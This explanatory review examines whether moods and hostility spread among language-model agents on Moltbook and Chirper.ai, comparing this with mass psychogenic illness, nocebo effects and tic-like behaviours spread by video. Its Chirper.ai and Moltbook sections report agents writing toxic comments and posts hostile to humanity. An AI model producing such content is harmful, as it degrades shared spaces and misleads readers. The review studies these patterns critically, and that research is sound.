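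The negative and positive shares did change. In the real data, 29.7% of replies to negative parents were negative and 17.0% were positive, compared with 19.6% and 26.7% when the labels were shuffled. Negative parents therefore had about 50% more negative replies than in the shuffled data, in place of positive ones. The table shows both dampening and some transmission, since replies mostly return to the forum's usual neutral tone, but not completely. The overall association between parent and reply tone is weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.145 (0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one).

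Positive tone persisted more than negative tone. After a positive parent, 45.1% of replies were positive, 18 percentage points above the rate for all comments, while a negative parent raised the negative share by 10 points. Models' politeness may contribute, since a thank-you is an easy reply to a kind message. Replies also turned from negative to positive 1.5 times as readily as from positive to negative, mostly because positive replies are more common in general. The ratio would be about 1.4 even if the labels were shuffled.

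The most active agents account for part of the negative pattern. Removing the most active tenth lowered the share of replies to negative posts that were also negative from 29.7% to 23.5%. An agent that always writes gloomily and mostly answers gloomy posts would add to the 29.7% without being influenced by the posts it answers. The drop doesn't show how much of the effect such agents cause, though, because removing the most active agents also changes how common negative replies are overall.

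### How quickly the effect fades

The table can be used to estimate how long a negative tone lasts. Suppose that an agent replies to a negative message, a second agent replies to the first, and so on, and that the same table applies every time. The first reply has a 29.7% chance of being negative. The second reply could follow a negative, neutral or positive first reply, so its chance of being negative is

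0.297 × 29.7% + 0.534 × 17.4% + 0.170 × 11.3% = 20.0%.

Repeating the calculation gives the following percentages.

| Replies after a negative message | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 29.7 | 53.4 | 17.0 |
| Second | 20.0 | 52.9 | 27.1 |
| Third | 18.2 | 51.9 | 29.9 |
| Long run | 17.7 | 51.5 | 30.8 |

Most of the excess is gone by the second reply. A positive tone fades a little more slowly. After a positive message, the chance of a positive tone is 45.1% in the first reply, 34.0% in the second and 31.5% in the third, approaching the same long-run figure of 30.8%.

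This calculation can be partly checked against the archive, because the researchers separated first replies, which answer a post, from later ones, which answer a comment. Of the first replies, 19.6% were negative and 27.7% were positive. Given those shares, the table predicts that later replies should be about 18% negative and 30% positive. They were actually 19.9% negative, 19.2% positive and 60.9% neutral. The prediction is roughly right for negative tone but much too high for positive tone, so the same table can't apply at every depth. This is unsurprising, because 87% of the replies used to build the table answer posts.

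Later replies may look more neutral partly because they are shorter, which leaves less room for emotion and gives a classifier less text to judge. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) measured length in 267 threads that went at least two replies deep. In threads started by accounts that posted at irregular times, the average length fell from 119 words in the post to 65 in the first reply and 16 in the second.

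Ben Chaabane and colleagues also tested whether moods carried over from one day to the next. They scored messages −1, 0 or +1 and averaged the scores by day. The tone of posts correlated at 0.55 with the tone of the same day's comments and at 0.54 with the next day's. They had expected contagion to make the next-day correlation stronger, so they took the result as evidence against lasting spread. But in Ning Li's data, comments on Moltbook came an average of 2.4 hours after the post, excluding the fastest automated accounts. Contagion through replies would therefore mostly happen within a day, and daily averages can't detect it.

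The daily figures also don't show that the forum recovers quickly from bad days. On the gloomiest tenth of days, posts averaged −0.079, compared with 0.011 over the whole period. Three days later, they still averaged −0.071, less than a tenth of the way back to the overall average. The researchers describe this as partial support for a quick recovery, which seems to overstate the evidence. The archive ends too soon after the worst day, 1 May, to show what followed.

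### Hostile messages

Feng and colleagues reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite, that conflict on Moltbook is contagious. Their classifier flagged a message as conflictual only if it contained insults, confrontation or other offensive language directed at someone else. Disagreement did not count, and neither did negative remarks about oneself. They then compared threads that began with conflict to threads that did not:

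- When a post contained no conflict, 3.6% of its comments did. When the post was conflictual, the figure was 13.7%.
- When an early comment contained no conflict, 11.1% of the replies to it did. When the early comment was conflictual, the figure was 25.9%.

These results are closer to the sentiment table than the two conclusions suggest, because one study emphasized the typical reply and the other the change. Conflictual comments were 10 percentage points more common under conflictual posts, and negative replies were 10 points more common under negative parents. The first increase looks much larger because its baseline was 3.6%, compared with 19.6% for the second. In both studies, most replies did not match the tone of the parent.

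The studies also measured different things. A message can be negative without being hostile, as when an agent mourns a deleted memory file, and a harmful message can be cheerful. *When Agents Talk* (2026) classed 18.3% of 228,684 Moltbook posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, more than twice the share that Ben chaabane and colleagues classed as negative. Insults may also provoke replies in kind more than sadness does, which would explain why the relative increase is larger for conflict. The studies used different classifiers and archives. Feng and colleagues merged ten collections that covered only the first month, while the sentiment study used one collection that continued into May.

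For comparison, Feng and colleagues labeled emotions on Reddit in the same way. Agents expressed more joy and trust, while people expressed more anger, particularly in comments. Conflict was about equally common in agents' and people's posts, but much rarer in agents' comments than in people's. Most conflictual comments on Moltbook received no reply, and the replies that did appear were mainly neutral. The researchers interpret the lack of replies as agents shunning hostile peers. However, hardly any comments on Moltbook receive replies, whatever their tone, so this is weak evidence of restraint.

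### Specific emotions

Three sentiment labels group fear and anger together as negative, although they lead to different replies. In *Modeling Emotional Dynamics in Agent-to-Agent Interactions on Moltbook*, Hasan and Shahid (2026) applied a classifier with 28 labels, including curiosity, grief and remorse, to agents' profiles, posts and comments from the forum's first 13 days. Neutral was by far the most common label in all three. Joy, curiosity and approval appeared fairly often, and anger, fear and disgust were rare. Labels varied more in comments than in posts, as in the sentiment study.

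They then tested whether an agent's comments were emotionally closer to its own profile or to the posts it was answering. They gave each emotion three coordinates between 0 and 1, for pleasantness, activation and sense of control. Fear, for example, is at 0.07, 0.84 and 0.29, and neutral is at 0.5 on all three. They averaged these coordinates for the profile, the posts and the comments, and measured the distances between the averages. Of the agents they could classify, the largest group was "stimulus-driven", meaning their comments were close to the posts and far from the profile.

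This may not show that agents pick up the emotion of what they read. Most posts and comments are neutral, so their tones will usually be close even if agents ignore the tone of posts. For example, an agent with an excited profile would count as stimulus-driven if it wrote flat comments under flat posts. The researchers could not classify the many agents that lacked a profile, posts or comments. They also analyzed only about a third of the 3.1 million comments, mostly because their translation tool failed on the rest. The forum's interface had returned at most 100 comments per post.

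### Toxic posts on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai, a social network that resembles X, has been open only to language model agents since 2023. Its longer history allows researchers to study repeated exposure. Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026), in *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, studied about 8 million English messages from the site. They classed the 10% of messages with the highest toxicity scores as toxic, and treated an agent as exposed to a post only if the agent had commented on it.

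Agents were more likely to write toxic comments in reply to toxic posts, although a substantial share of toxic comments replied to posts that were not toxic. Agents that had answered more posts were more likely to have written a toxic comment. The number of toxic posts an agent had answered alone predicted, with 87% accuracy, whether it ever wrote a toxic comment.

The chance that an agent has written at least one toxic comment can rise with repeated exposure even if exposure has no effect, because agents that comment more have more chances to write one. If every comment had a 2% chance of being toxic, whatever the agent had read, that chance would be 64% after 50 comments and 95% after 150. Coppolillo and colleagues found the same steady rise with exposure to posts that were not toxic. Their better evidence is that the probability was significantly higher for toxic posts than for the same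 number of other posts. But this difference could also arise because agents choose which posts to answer, and those prone to insults may choose toxic ones.

Human creators give each agent on Chirper.ai a written description. About 68% of the agents that wrote toxic comments had descriptions that did not call for toxic content, based on a Gemini model's classification. The descriptions therefore can't explain all the toxicity, but exposure isn't necessarily the cause of the rest. The underlying models are also old, and newer ones might respond quite differently. One open model with 34 billion parameters wrote 48% of the content, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 35%.

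If toxicity spread easily between agents, toxic agents should end up connected to one another. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) measured this among 32,000 agents on the same site, 31% of which had posted something toxic at least once. Its measure is 0 if toxic agents follow one another no more than chance would predict and 1 if toxic and non-toxic agents never follow each other. It was 0.064 for the agents, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two networks of people. This weak clustering is hard to interpret, though, because following may have had little to do with what the agents read. Coppolillo and colleagues found no meaningful link between the accounts an agent followed and the posts it engaged with.

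Toxic posts on Chirper.ai did not reliably attract attention, unlike negative posts on Moltbook. About 80% of the agents who wrote a toxic post got slightly more engagement on their other posts. The remaining 20% got far more engagement on their toxic posts.

### Lasting influence between agents

A reply that matches its parent's tone shows at most a momentary effect. For a mood to spread through a forum, an agent would have to carry it from one thread to another. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents on Moltbook carry anything away from a discussion. Each time an agent commented on a post, they did the following:

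1. They took the agent's 20 posts before the comment and its 20 posts after it.
2. They measured how similar each set was to the post the agent had commented on.
3. They repeated the comparison with a random post from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

If agents absorb what they discuss, their later posts should be more similar to the post they discussed than their earlier ones were. The average change in similarity was about zero, both in meaning and in the phrases used, and it was practically the same for the random posts. Agents' posts were as likely to become less similar to a post they had discussed as more similar.

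Votes made no difference either. Li and colleagues split each agent's history into blocks of ten posts and checked whether each block moved towards the best-scoring posts in the previous one. The blocks did so no more than when the scores were shuffled. Agents may have had little to learn from, since *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that downvotes are nearly absent from Moltbook.

Feng and colleagues found that, for 71% of the agents they examined, posts were less similar to the agent's stated persona after its most upvoted post than before. But in a separate test, they found that agents drifted away from their personas over the first week regardless, so the change may just be part of a drift that was already happening.

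Hashemi and Macy found apparent lasting influence among agents on Chirper.ai. Agents connected by a follow became more similar the longer they were connected, with similarity increasing about sixfold over a year. The same was true of 4,805 agents that had started without a description. Chirper.ai gives each agent access to its stored past posts and actions, which could let influence accumulate. However, if all the agents on the site were drifting towards one style, connected agents would grow more alike without influencing each other. Hashemi and Macy also found that the site's posts became easier for an automated detector to recognize as AI-written over time, which hints at such a drift.

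Li and colleagues measured topics and wording, so they could have missed a change of mood that affected neither. Still, we would expect their result from agents that start new sessions without notes on earlier discussions.

### What the forum records leave out

Moltbook has few reply chains, so it is hard to test whether moods spread along them. In Ning Li's data, 93.8% of comments answered a post directly. *Agents in the Wild* classes 88.8% of comments as shallow, and Feng and colleagues found that only 0.5% of conversations reached replies to replies. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only about 1% of the time in Ning Li's data and 4% in *Agents in the Wild*. A feedback loop like the one between two copies of Claude can hardly start under these conditions.

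People are behind some of the accounts on Moltbook. Its agents usually run on software that wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post on a fairly steady schedule. Ning Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each account's posts by their average. A result below 0.5 suggests an agent on its own schedule, and one above 1 suggests a person prompting it at irregular times. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to judge, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1. An irregular schedule doesn't prove that a person prompted the agent, and Li had no accounts already known to be autonomous or human-prompted to check the method against.

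Some of the forum's most emotional content seems to have depended on people. Moltbook shut down for 44 hours after a security breach, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Posts hostile to humanity fell from 0.43% of the total before the shutdown to 0.06% after it. If agents had been picking up this hostility from one another, the share should have fallen less.

Automated spam distorts the records too. Four accounts wrote about 32% of the comments in Ning Li's initial sample, nearly all on 5 February. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. *When Agents Talk* describes two campaigns that produced up to about 5,000 posts in a minute. A script that leaves the same bland comment under everything makes agents seem to dampen emotion more than they do. One person running several angry accounts that reply to each other would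 make moods seem more contagious than they are.

The archives are also far from complete. By 10 February, Moltbook's counters showed 3.86 million comments. The archive that Ben chaabane and colleagues used runs 12 weeks past that date but contains fewer than 1.5 million, so it must be missing most comments, and its averages for comments per post are too low. The ratio of 3.6 between negative and neutral posts would also be wrong if the archive captured some kinds of thread more fully than others.

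### Shared subjects

Even a complete record would leave the main problem, which is that agents in the same thread are writing about the same thing. To see how much this could matter, suppose that half of a forum's messages are about software failures, of which 35% are negative, and half are about hobbies, of which 5% are negative. Suppose also that agents ignore the tone of the message they answer.

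On this forum, 20% of messages are negative. Seven out of eight of these are in the threads about failures, where the next message also has a 35% chance of being negative. Replies to negative messages are therefore negative 31% of the time, compared with 17% for replies to other messages. On Moltbook, the figures are 30% after negative messages and 17% after neutral ones. A forum without contagion could therefore produce much the same table. Shuffling the replies would not reveal this, because it moves them between subjects as well as between parent messages.

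The same argument applies to conflict, since some subjects attract insults. It also applies to toxic posts on Chirper.ai. None of these studies controlled what agents read, unlike a well-known Facebook experiment that controlled what people saw in their news feeds.

The two explanations make different predictions about long threads. If agents react only to the tone of the post they are answering, a negative post should have little effect by the second or third reply. If the subject sets the tone, the tone should last as long as the thread stays on that subject, and in the invented forum the tenth reply to a negative post would be as likely to be negative as the first. The published tables can't be used to test this because they don't separate later replies by the tone of the original post.

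## How do mass psychogenic illness and symptom reports spread among people?

Mass psychogenic illness is the spread of symptoms through a group when no physical cause explains them. The people affected usually share a belief about what is making them ill, such as a gas leak. Doctors also call it mass sociogenic illness, and older accounts call it mass hysteria. It can be hard to tell whether people who fall ill together influenced one another or were exposed to the same hazard, and the same difficulty arises with gloomy replies in one thread.

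Mass psychogenic illness has two common forms. In the anxiety form, a group suddenly fears a threat and its members develop headaches, nausea, dizziness or breathlessness. In the motor form, people twitch, tremble, convulse or lose the use of a limb. According to the review *The Rise of Functional Tic-Like Behaviors* (2022), anxiety symptoms typically pass within 24 hours, while motor symptoms develop over weeks or months and then gradually fade.

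A secondary school in Singapore had a typical anxiety outbreak in August 1985. Several students noticed an odd smell, and 65 students and a teacher developed chills, headaches, nausea and breathlessness. A rumour was already going round that gas had leaked in from a nearby building site. Tests found nothing. Investigators noted that students who believed the rumour fell ill, while those indifferent to it did not.

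The motor form appeared at a school in Chemnitz, Germany, in 1906, when girls' hands and arms began to shake during writing lessons. The tremor spread from two girls to 21 in four weeks, yet they could still do gymnastics and every manual task except writing normally.

Most reports from before the twentieth century describe motor symptoms, often in convents, factories or schools with harsh discipline. Later reports more often describe anxiety about air, food or water. Researchers have had little success finding a type of person prone to either form. Workers who fell ill were more extroverted than their coworkers at a fish-packing plant, but less extroverted than their coworkers at an electronics plant.

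### How an outbreak develops

Researchers have pieced together a typical sequence from case reports:

1. **A trigger.** Someone notices a strange smell or sees a classmate collapse.
2. **A believable threat.** People need a reason to think the trigger is dangerous. One fainting pupil would not normally start an outbreak. But a Rhode Island elementary school had one during the 1991 Gulf War, when the news was full of chemical weapons.
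3. **Attention to the body.** Worried people check themselves for symptoms and often find some, because mild symptoms are common. After an oil spill off Wales in 1996, 39% of exposed people reported at least one symptom, but so did 20% of people who had not been near the oil. Anxiety adds symptoms of its own, since breathing too fast makes people dizzy.
4. **Seeing others fall ill.** Each new case makes the threat more believable to those who see it or hear about it.
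5. **The response.** Ambulances, protective suits and news reports can seem to confirm that something is wrong.

In 1988, recruits at an army barracks in California mistook the smell of brush fires for toxic fumes, and some had trouble breathing. Medics overestimated how ill some of them were and "resuscitated" them. Recruits who saw this, or saw others with symptoms, were three times as likely to report symptoms themselves. This figure doesn't separate the effect of seeing sick people from the effect of seeing medics treat them.

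### A Tennessee high school in 1998

On 12 November 1998, a teacher at Warren County High School in McMinnville, Tennessee, smelled something like gasoline in her classroom. She soon had a headache, nausea, dizziness and shortness of breath, and several of her students developed similar symptoms. As the class left the room, more students felt ill and someone set off the fire alarm. Many students and staff then watched emergency crews from three counties arrive and an ambulance take the teacher away.

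Jones, Craig and colleagues (2000), in *Mass Psychogenic Illness Attributed to Toxic Exposure at a High School*, report that 100 people went to the local emergency room on the first day of an outbreak at a high school, and 38 stayed overnight. The fire department, the gas company and state safety officials found no problem, and the school reopened the following Monday. On Tuesday, several students fell ill, ambulances came again, and another 71 people went to the emergency room.

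A much larger investigation followed. Investigators took more than 220 air samples, surveyed the area from the air, explored nearby caves and drilled core samples in and around the school. Laboratories tested blood from 98 people and urine from 100 for pesticides, mercury and other poisons. The only trace of a pesticide was in a sealed space between two walls, where investigators expected it because the builders had used it. Investigators found nothing that could have caused the illness.

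The pattern of cases was also hard to reconcile with a gas. People fell ill in 36 classrooms served by several independent ventilation systems. They used more than 30 words to describe the smell. Six people became ill outdoors, four at home, and two while visiting students in hospital. Of the 186 people whose symptoms Jones and colleagues could examine, 41 reported a fever, but medical records showed only one temperature above 37.7°C.

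The first smell may still have been real. Several floor drains in the teacher's classroom had dry traps, so they could no longer keep gas out of the room. A harmless smell from a drain would be enough of a trigger.

A month later, 284 students in 16 classrooms filled in a questionnaire, and 71 of them had been ill. The table shows how often students fell ill with and without each factor.

| Factor | Ill, with the factor | Ill, without it | Ratio |
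|---|---|---|---|
| Reported an unusual smell | 49% | 14% | 3.5 |
| Knew that a classmate was ill | 46% | 13% | 3.4 |
| Was female | 33% | 14% | 2.4 |
| Saw another ill person | 40% | 16% | 2.4 |

These ratios fit the proposed mechanism, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Students who had been ill had more reason to remember a smell or a sick classmate, and some may have seen other patients only after reaching the emergency room. A leak could also have made classmates ill together, because they breathe the same air. The best evidence against a leak is that illness was unrelated to where students had been in the school before the alarm.

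The outbreak led to 18,000 lost person-days of school and work and more than $93,000 in medical charges. Local media were still reporting on people with persistent headaches more than a month later.

### Expecting harm

Experimenters can isolate the effect of expectation by leading people to expect harm from something harmless. Researchers can't isolate it by studying an outbreak, because nobody controls what the people in it are exposed to. Symptoms caused by expecting harm are called a nocebo effect, by analogy with the placebo effect.

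Some people attribute their symptoms to electromagnetic fields from phone masts. *Symptom Presentation in Idiopathic Environmental Intolerance With Attribution to Electromagnetic Fields* reanalyzes two experiments in which such people judged whether a mast was on or off. They reported more discomfort, and more numerous and severe symptoms, when they believed it was on, whether or not it actually was. The belief may not have come first, though, since people who happened to feel worse may have concluded that the mast was on.

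People near wind farms have reported headaches, nausea, poor sleep and many other symptoms, which some people attribute to infrasound, sound too low to hear. Crichton and colleagues argued in *The Link between Health Complaints and Wind Turbines* (2014) that negative expectations could explain these reports. To test the effect of expectations in a separate experiment, they randomly assigned 54 volunteers to watch a film presenting infrasound as either harmful or harmless. Each volunteer then spent ten minutes exposed to infrasound and ten minutes without it, not knowing which was which. Those who had watched the alarming film reported more symptoms than before in both sessions, and the others reported no change.

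Short laboratory sessions can't show that expectation causes years of poor sleep, but records of complaints offer some support for its role outside the laboratory. *The Pattern of Complaints about Australian Wind Farms* reports that complaints did not match where and when companies had built turbines, although we would expect them to if the sound itself caused the symptoms. It also cites 18 reviews that found very little evidence of direct harm.

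Vaccine trials, in which some participants unknowingly receive a placebo injection, provide evidence from many more people. In 2022, Julia Haas and colleagues pooled 12 trials of COVID-19 vaccines. After the first dose, 35% of placebo recipients reported general symptoms such as headache or fatigue, compared with 46% of vaccine recipients. The placebo rate was 76% of the vaccine rate, and the researchers attributed that share of the vaccine group's symptoms to nocebo responses. The true share must be smaller, since some people would have had a headache that week without any injection. To measure it, a trial would need a third group that received no injection.

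Such expectations can also spread through a school. In Jordan in September 1998, about 800 children believed that a tetanus and diphtheria vaccine had made them ill, and hospitals admitted 122 of them. For the vast majority, the vaccine was not the cause.

### Tic-like movements in Le Roy

Tics are sudden, repeated movements or sounds, such as blinking or throat-clearing. People with Tourette syndrome have both kinds for a long time, starting in childhood. Between August 2011 and January 2012, 19 students, all but one of them girls, suddenly developed movements that resembled tics at a school in Le Roy, New York.

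Owens's *Three of the original 12 students with tic-like symptoms in Le Roy* summarizes the state health department's report on the first 12 cases. The department found that the students shared no exposure apart from attending the same school. Some people suspected the HPV vaccine, but only seven of the students had received it, and six of them became ill more than a year after their last dose. The department concluded that the students had mass psychogenic illness, though it was unsure how much this explained the symptoms of three who already had a related condition.

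That diagnosis was based partly on stress, but estimates of how many students were under stress differ. The department identified significant stressors in 11 of the first 12 students. The neurologist Jonathan Mink, whose centre saw most of the patients, found clear stressors in only 10 of all 19, according to Neurology Reviews' *Mass Psychogenic Illness* (2018). The two must have used different standards, and an investigator with a loose enough standard could find stress in almost any teenager.

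Mink also noted that many of the girls had posted videos or detailed descriptions of their symptoms online. Doctors had long thought that these outbreaks spread when people see someone with symptoms, and a video lets anyone with a phone see them.

### Tic-like behaviours on YouTube and TikTok

In February 2019, a young German man with Tourette syndrome launched the YouTube channel *Gewitter im Kopf* ("thunderstorm in the head"), which gained more than two million subscribers. Three months later, a Tourette clinic in Hanover saw the first of a series of young patients with very similar symptoms. In *Stop that! It's not Tourette's*, Müller-Vahl, Pisarenko and colleagues (2022) describe patients who shouted the same phrases as the YouTuber, such as "flying sharks", in the same low voice. Some, like him, had named their condition. The researchers called this the first outbreak to spread only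 through social media.

Clinics elsewhere saw a surge in similar cases during the COVID-19 pandemic. Doctors call the symptoms functional tic-like behaviours. "Functional" means they come from how the nervous system is working, without any damage that would explain them. *Update on the Pathophysiology and Management of Tics* (2026) attributes the 2020 rise largely to the pandemic, with social media as another important trigger.

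Functional tic-like behaviours differ from Tourette syndrome in several ways. The figures in the table come from a comparison of 32 Hanover patients with 1,032 people with Tourette syndrome. *A systematic review to characterize functional tic-like behaviors* (Gary, Shaw and McGuire, 2026) includes this comparison among its 39 studies. The table's other information comes from that review and from Müller-Vahl and colleagues.

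| | Tourette syndrome | Functional tic-like behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Average age at onset | 7.0 | 19.2 |
| Onset | Gradual | Abrupt |
| Typical movements | Simple, mostly in the eyes and face | Complex, mostly in the arms and body |
| Course | Comes and goes | Often gets steadily worse at first |
| Obscene or socially inappropriate symptoms | 28.1% | 96.9% |
| Female | 22.6% | 50% in Hanover, more in most other places |

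The sounds differ as well as the movements. Fremer, Szejko and colleagues (2025) report in *Correction* that the patients they had described in *Mass social media-induced illness presenting with Tourette-like behavior* had an average of 18.8 complex vocal symptoms, such as words and phrases, and 2.2 simple ones.

Other signs are less reliable. People with Tourette syndrome often feel an urge before a tic and can hold it back for a while. Mink reported that the Le Roy students had no such urge and could not suppress their movements, but the Hanover comparison found no significant difference in either the urge or the ability to suppress movements. The two conditions also overlap, since nearly half of the 32 Hanover patients already had Tourette syndrome.

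### How much the videos explain

Timing and resemblance suggest that the videos caused the symptoms. All the patients Müller-Vahl and colleagues describe said they had watched the channel before or while their symptoms developed, and the copied phrases are hard to explain otherwise. The proportion of girls also seems to vary with the performer. Half of the Hanover patients were male. A clinic in Calgary, Canada, where the best-known performer was a young woman on TikTok, saw about nine female patients for every male one.

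But videos can shape an illness without causing it, since a teenager who was going to develop functional symptoms anyway might copy familiar ones. Nobody checked how many healthy teenagers had also watched the channel, and since it had two million subscribers, many probably had. The Hanover clinic diagnosed 53 patients over four years, or about one for every 40,000 subscribers. Many other people with symptoms must have gone elsewhere or never seen a doctor, but watching was clearly not enough to make most viewers ill.

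Not every patient reported watching tic-related videos. Gary and colleagues cite a Danish group of 28 adolescents, 96% of whom had seen tic-related content on social media, and a group of 105 patients in Birmingham, England, of whom only about half had.

Müller-Vahl and colleagues also blame the pandemic, anxiety about climate change and a society that prizes being exceptional. They offer little evidence for these wider causes, and the first patients arrived in Hanover months before the pandemic began.

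### Recovery

Most patients seem to recover or improve. Hartung, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Follow-Up of Patients with Mass Social Media-Induced Illness*, interviewed 30 of the 53 Hanover patients, or their caregivers, an average of 26 months after their first assessment. Seven patients reported complete remission, 16 much improvement, three minimal improvement and four no change, and none reported getting worse. In total, 87% recovered or improved. Gary and colleagues give the figure as 77%, which matches the total if the three patients with minimal improvement are excluded.

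Patients who were younger, male or not depressed did better, as did those who saw a specialist sooner after their symptoms began. Neither changes in daily time on social media nor psychotherapy made a significant difference, but only four patients had gone without psychotherapy, so the study could hardly have detected a benefit from it.

The results depend on patients' own ratings, 23 of the original 53 did not take part, and there was no untreated comparison group. Most studies of the condition also lack one. Gary and colleagues found only two treatment studies, neither with a control group.

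### The Facebook experiment

The tic studies didn't randomly assign these patients to watch or avoid a video, so they can't establish how much one person's posts affect another. Facebook could run a randomized experiment on emotion because it decides what its users see.

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, changed the news feeds of 689,003 users for one week in January 2012. Some users' feeds omitted a portion of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and other users' feeds omitted a portion that contained negative words. Each time a user loaded the feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being omitted, depending on the user. Control groups' feeds omitted a similar proportion of posts at random.

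The researchers then counted emotional words in the users' own posts. The table shows the difference from the control groups, in percentage points of all the words users wrote.

| Posts removed | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Negative | +0.06 | −0.07 |

All the changes are in the direction that contagion predicts, but they are tiny. The largest is one fewer positive word in every thousand, with a Cohen's d of 0.02, or a fiftieth of a standard deviation. If we picked one user at random from the group shown fewer positive posts and one from its control group, the first would have written the smaller share of positive words about 50.6% of the time, assuming a normal distribution. Detecting an effect this small takes a very large experiment.

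Because users were randomly assigned to lose different posts, events in their lives can't explain the difference. The experiment also showed that text can produce the effect without a face or a voice. But it did not fully separate tone from subject, because removing a cheerful post about a wedding also removes the news of the wedding. Kramer and colleagues replied that if the news itself caused the effect, bad news should have had a stronger effect than good news, and it did not. That argument is indirect, and word counts measure what people write more than how they feel.

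The experiment became better known for the ethical concerns it raised than for its results. Facebook had not asked users for specific consent, and the researchers relied instead on the data policy that everyone accepts when opening an account. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked or studied, had decided that its review board need not oversee the project because Facebook had run it for internal purposes.

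In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. He added that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects, and he defended the decision to publish.

### Missed physical causes

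No test can confirm mass psychogenic illness, so doctors look for typical features and rule out other causes. These features include symptoms that come and go quickly, unusual anxiety, spread by sight or conversation, and more female than male patients. However, they can mislead doctors. In 1990, an outbreak of stomach pain, nausea and vomiting among pupils at a British school had several of these features, but tests later found that a pesticide had contaminated the cucumbers.

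In a much more serious mistake, investigators made only a brief inspection before blaming mass psychogenic illness for symptoms among garment workers in Puerto Rico, most of them women. The real cause was toxic fumes, which led to lasting disease and some deaths. Doctors who treat a mostly female group as evidence of mass psychogenic illness may look less hard for a workplace hazard, which makes such errors more likely.

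Psychogenic outbreaks are also a minority of the incidents that investigators see. Neurology Reviews describes a British study of 280 chemical incidents, of which 19 were probably or very probably psychogenic, or 16% of those in which people reported symptoms. Reports of illness after a chemical incident are therefore not, on their own, a reason to assume a psychological cause.

Jones and colleagues point out that testing for everything can convince people there is something to find, and that more tests produce more false alarms. If each of 220 air samples had a 1% chance of a false positive, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be 89%. Officials would then have to explain the false positive to frightened parents. In Tennessee, three senior health officials had independently suggested a psychogenic cause before the full investigation began, but community anxiety made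 it hard to stop there.

### What patients hear

Many patients take a diagnosis of mass psychogenic illness as an accusation of pretending. In *Responding to Mass Psychogenic Illness*, an editorial on the Tennessee outbreak, Wessely (2000) wrote that the students' symptoms were genuine. Fear changes breathing, heart rate and muscle tension, and the resulting pain or dizziness is as real as any other. The diagnosis is a claim about what caused the symptoms, and someone can reject it without doubting that the patient is suffering.

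In practice, people can easily miss this distinction. Wessely suggested that people whose honesty seems to be in question may stay ill because recovering would appear to prove the doubters right. When 34 workers on a New York bridge fell ill with similar symptoms, their employer declined to endorse a psychological explanation, saying it did not want to make light of what had happened. Researchers' language can also offend patients. Müller-Vahl and colleagues link the tic-like behaviours to a culture that promotes "attention-seeking", which a patient could easily hear as an accusation of faking.

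Hartung and colleagues followed 30 patients, 11 of whom said that knowing the diagnosis had helped them improve. But patients who accepted the diagnosis did not recover significantly better than those who were unsure about it or rejected it.

It is also unclear what officials should tell the public. Wessely thought that firmly stating that the symptoms were psychological would probably limit their spread but might alienate people who were already ill. Timothy Jones, who led the Tennessee study, told The Batavian that giving this explanation at a public meeting was one of the most stressful things he had done in his career. Yet the Tennessee outbreak had subsided after officials announced only that the tests were normal and the school was safe. In Le Roy, symptoms declined rapidly once doctors had established the diagnosis, according to Müller-Vahl and colleagues. Neither case shows what would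 have happened if officials had done the opposite.

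## Are waves of distress among agents like mass psychogenic illness?

A wave of distressed posts from agents can look like an outbreak of mass psychogenic illness even if no agent has influenced another, because copies of one model with similar instructions may write the same distressed message without reading each other's posts. Researchers can rarely tell whether people in an outbreak influenced one another, but they can often tell with agents by running the same agent again with a message added or removed.

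Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, a blog post about the forum's first weekend, reports that some of the most popular discussions were about agents' supposed horror at regularly losing their memories. Ning Li cites an analysis in which positive sentiment on the forum fell by 43% over its first three days, though neutral posts could account for much of the drop.

Commentators have mostly applied the language of hysteria to the humans watching. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) used it for people's alarm at the idea of bots organizing themselves. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 suggested that the excitement was a collective "ensorcellment" of people who read too much into generated text. No researcher seems to have argued in detail that the agents themselves go through anything like mass psychogenic illness. The comparison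 is an analogy, useful mainly for working out what to test.

### The comparison, point by point

Human outbreaks usually start with an ambiguous event, such as an odd smell, and a believable threat that explains it. In Durupinar's lane simulation, however, four panicking agents alarmed others that had no stated reason for fear. On Moltbook, the trigger often seems to have been a person. Ning Li traced six viral themes, such as claims of consciousness and an invented religion, to the accounts that first posted about them. Four began with accounts whose irregular posting times suggest human prompting, one followed the platform's suggestions to agents, and one was unclear. The threads about memory loss also differ from a rumour about gas because the memory loss is real.

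People pick up the symptoms of mass psychogenic illness "by sight and sound", in person or through the media, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Investigators at a school have to ask pupils afterwards what they saw and smelled, whereas software can log exactly what an agent has read. Moltbook's public archives are not much better than the pupils' recollections, though, because they show which posts an agent answered but not which others it read.

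Researchers have struggled to find a type of person prone to outbreaks, although according to Big Think, outbreaks tend to occur in groups with shared fears and a sense of community. Durupinar's agents had no representation of a group. Their susceptibility depended on the model and on a few lines of the prompt. Agents described as neurotic rated even a celebration as slightly unpleasant, while those described as stable rated it as pleasant, but the difference almost vanished when Durupinar deleted the personality description. The description affected Llama 3.1 8B about as strongly as Gemini but had little effect on GPT-4o-mini. Agents with the same model and prompt should therefore be about equally susceptible, whereas many people in a typical outbreak stay well.

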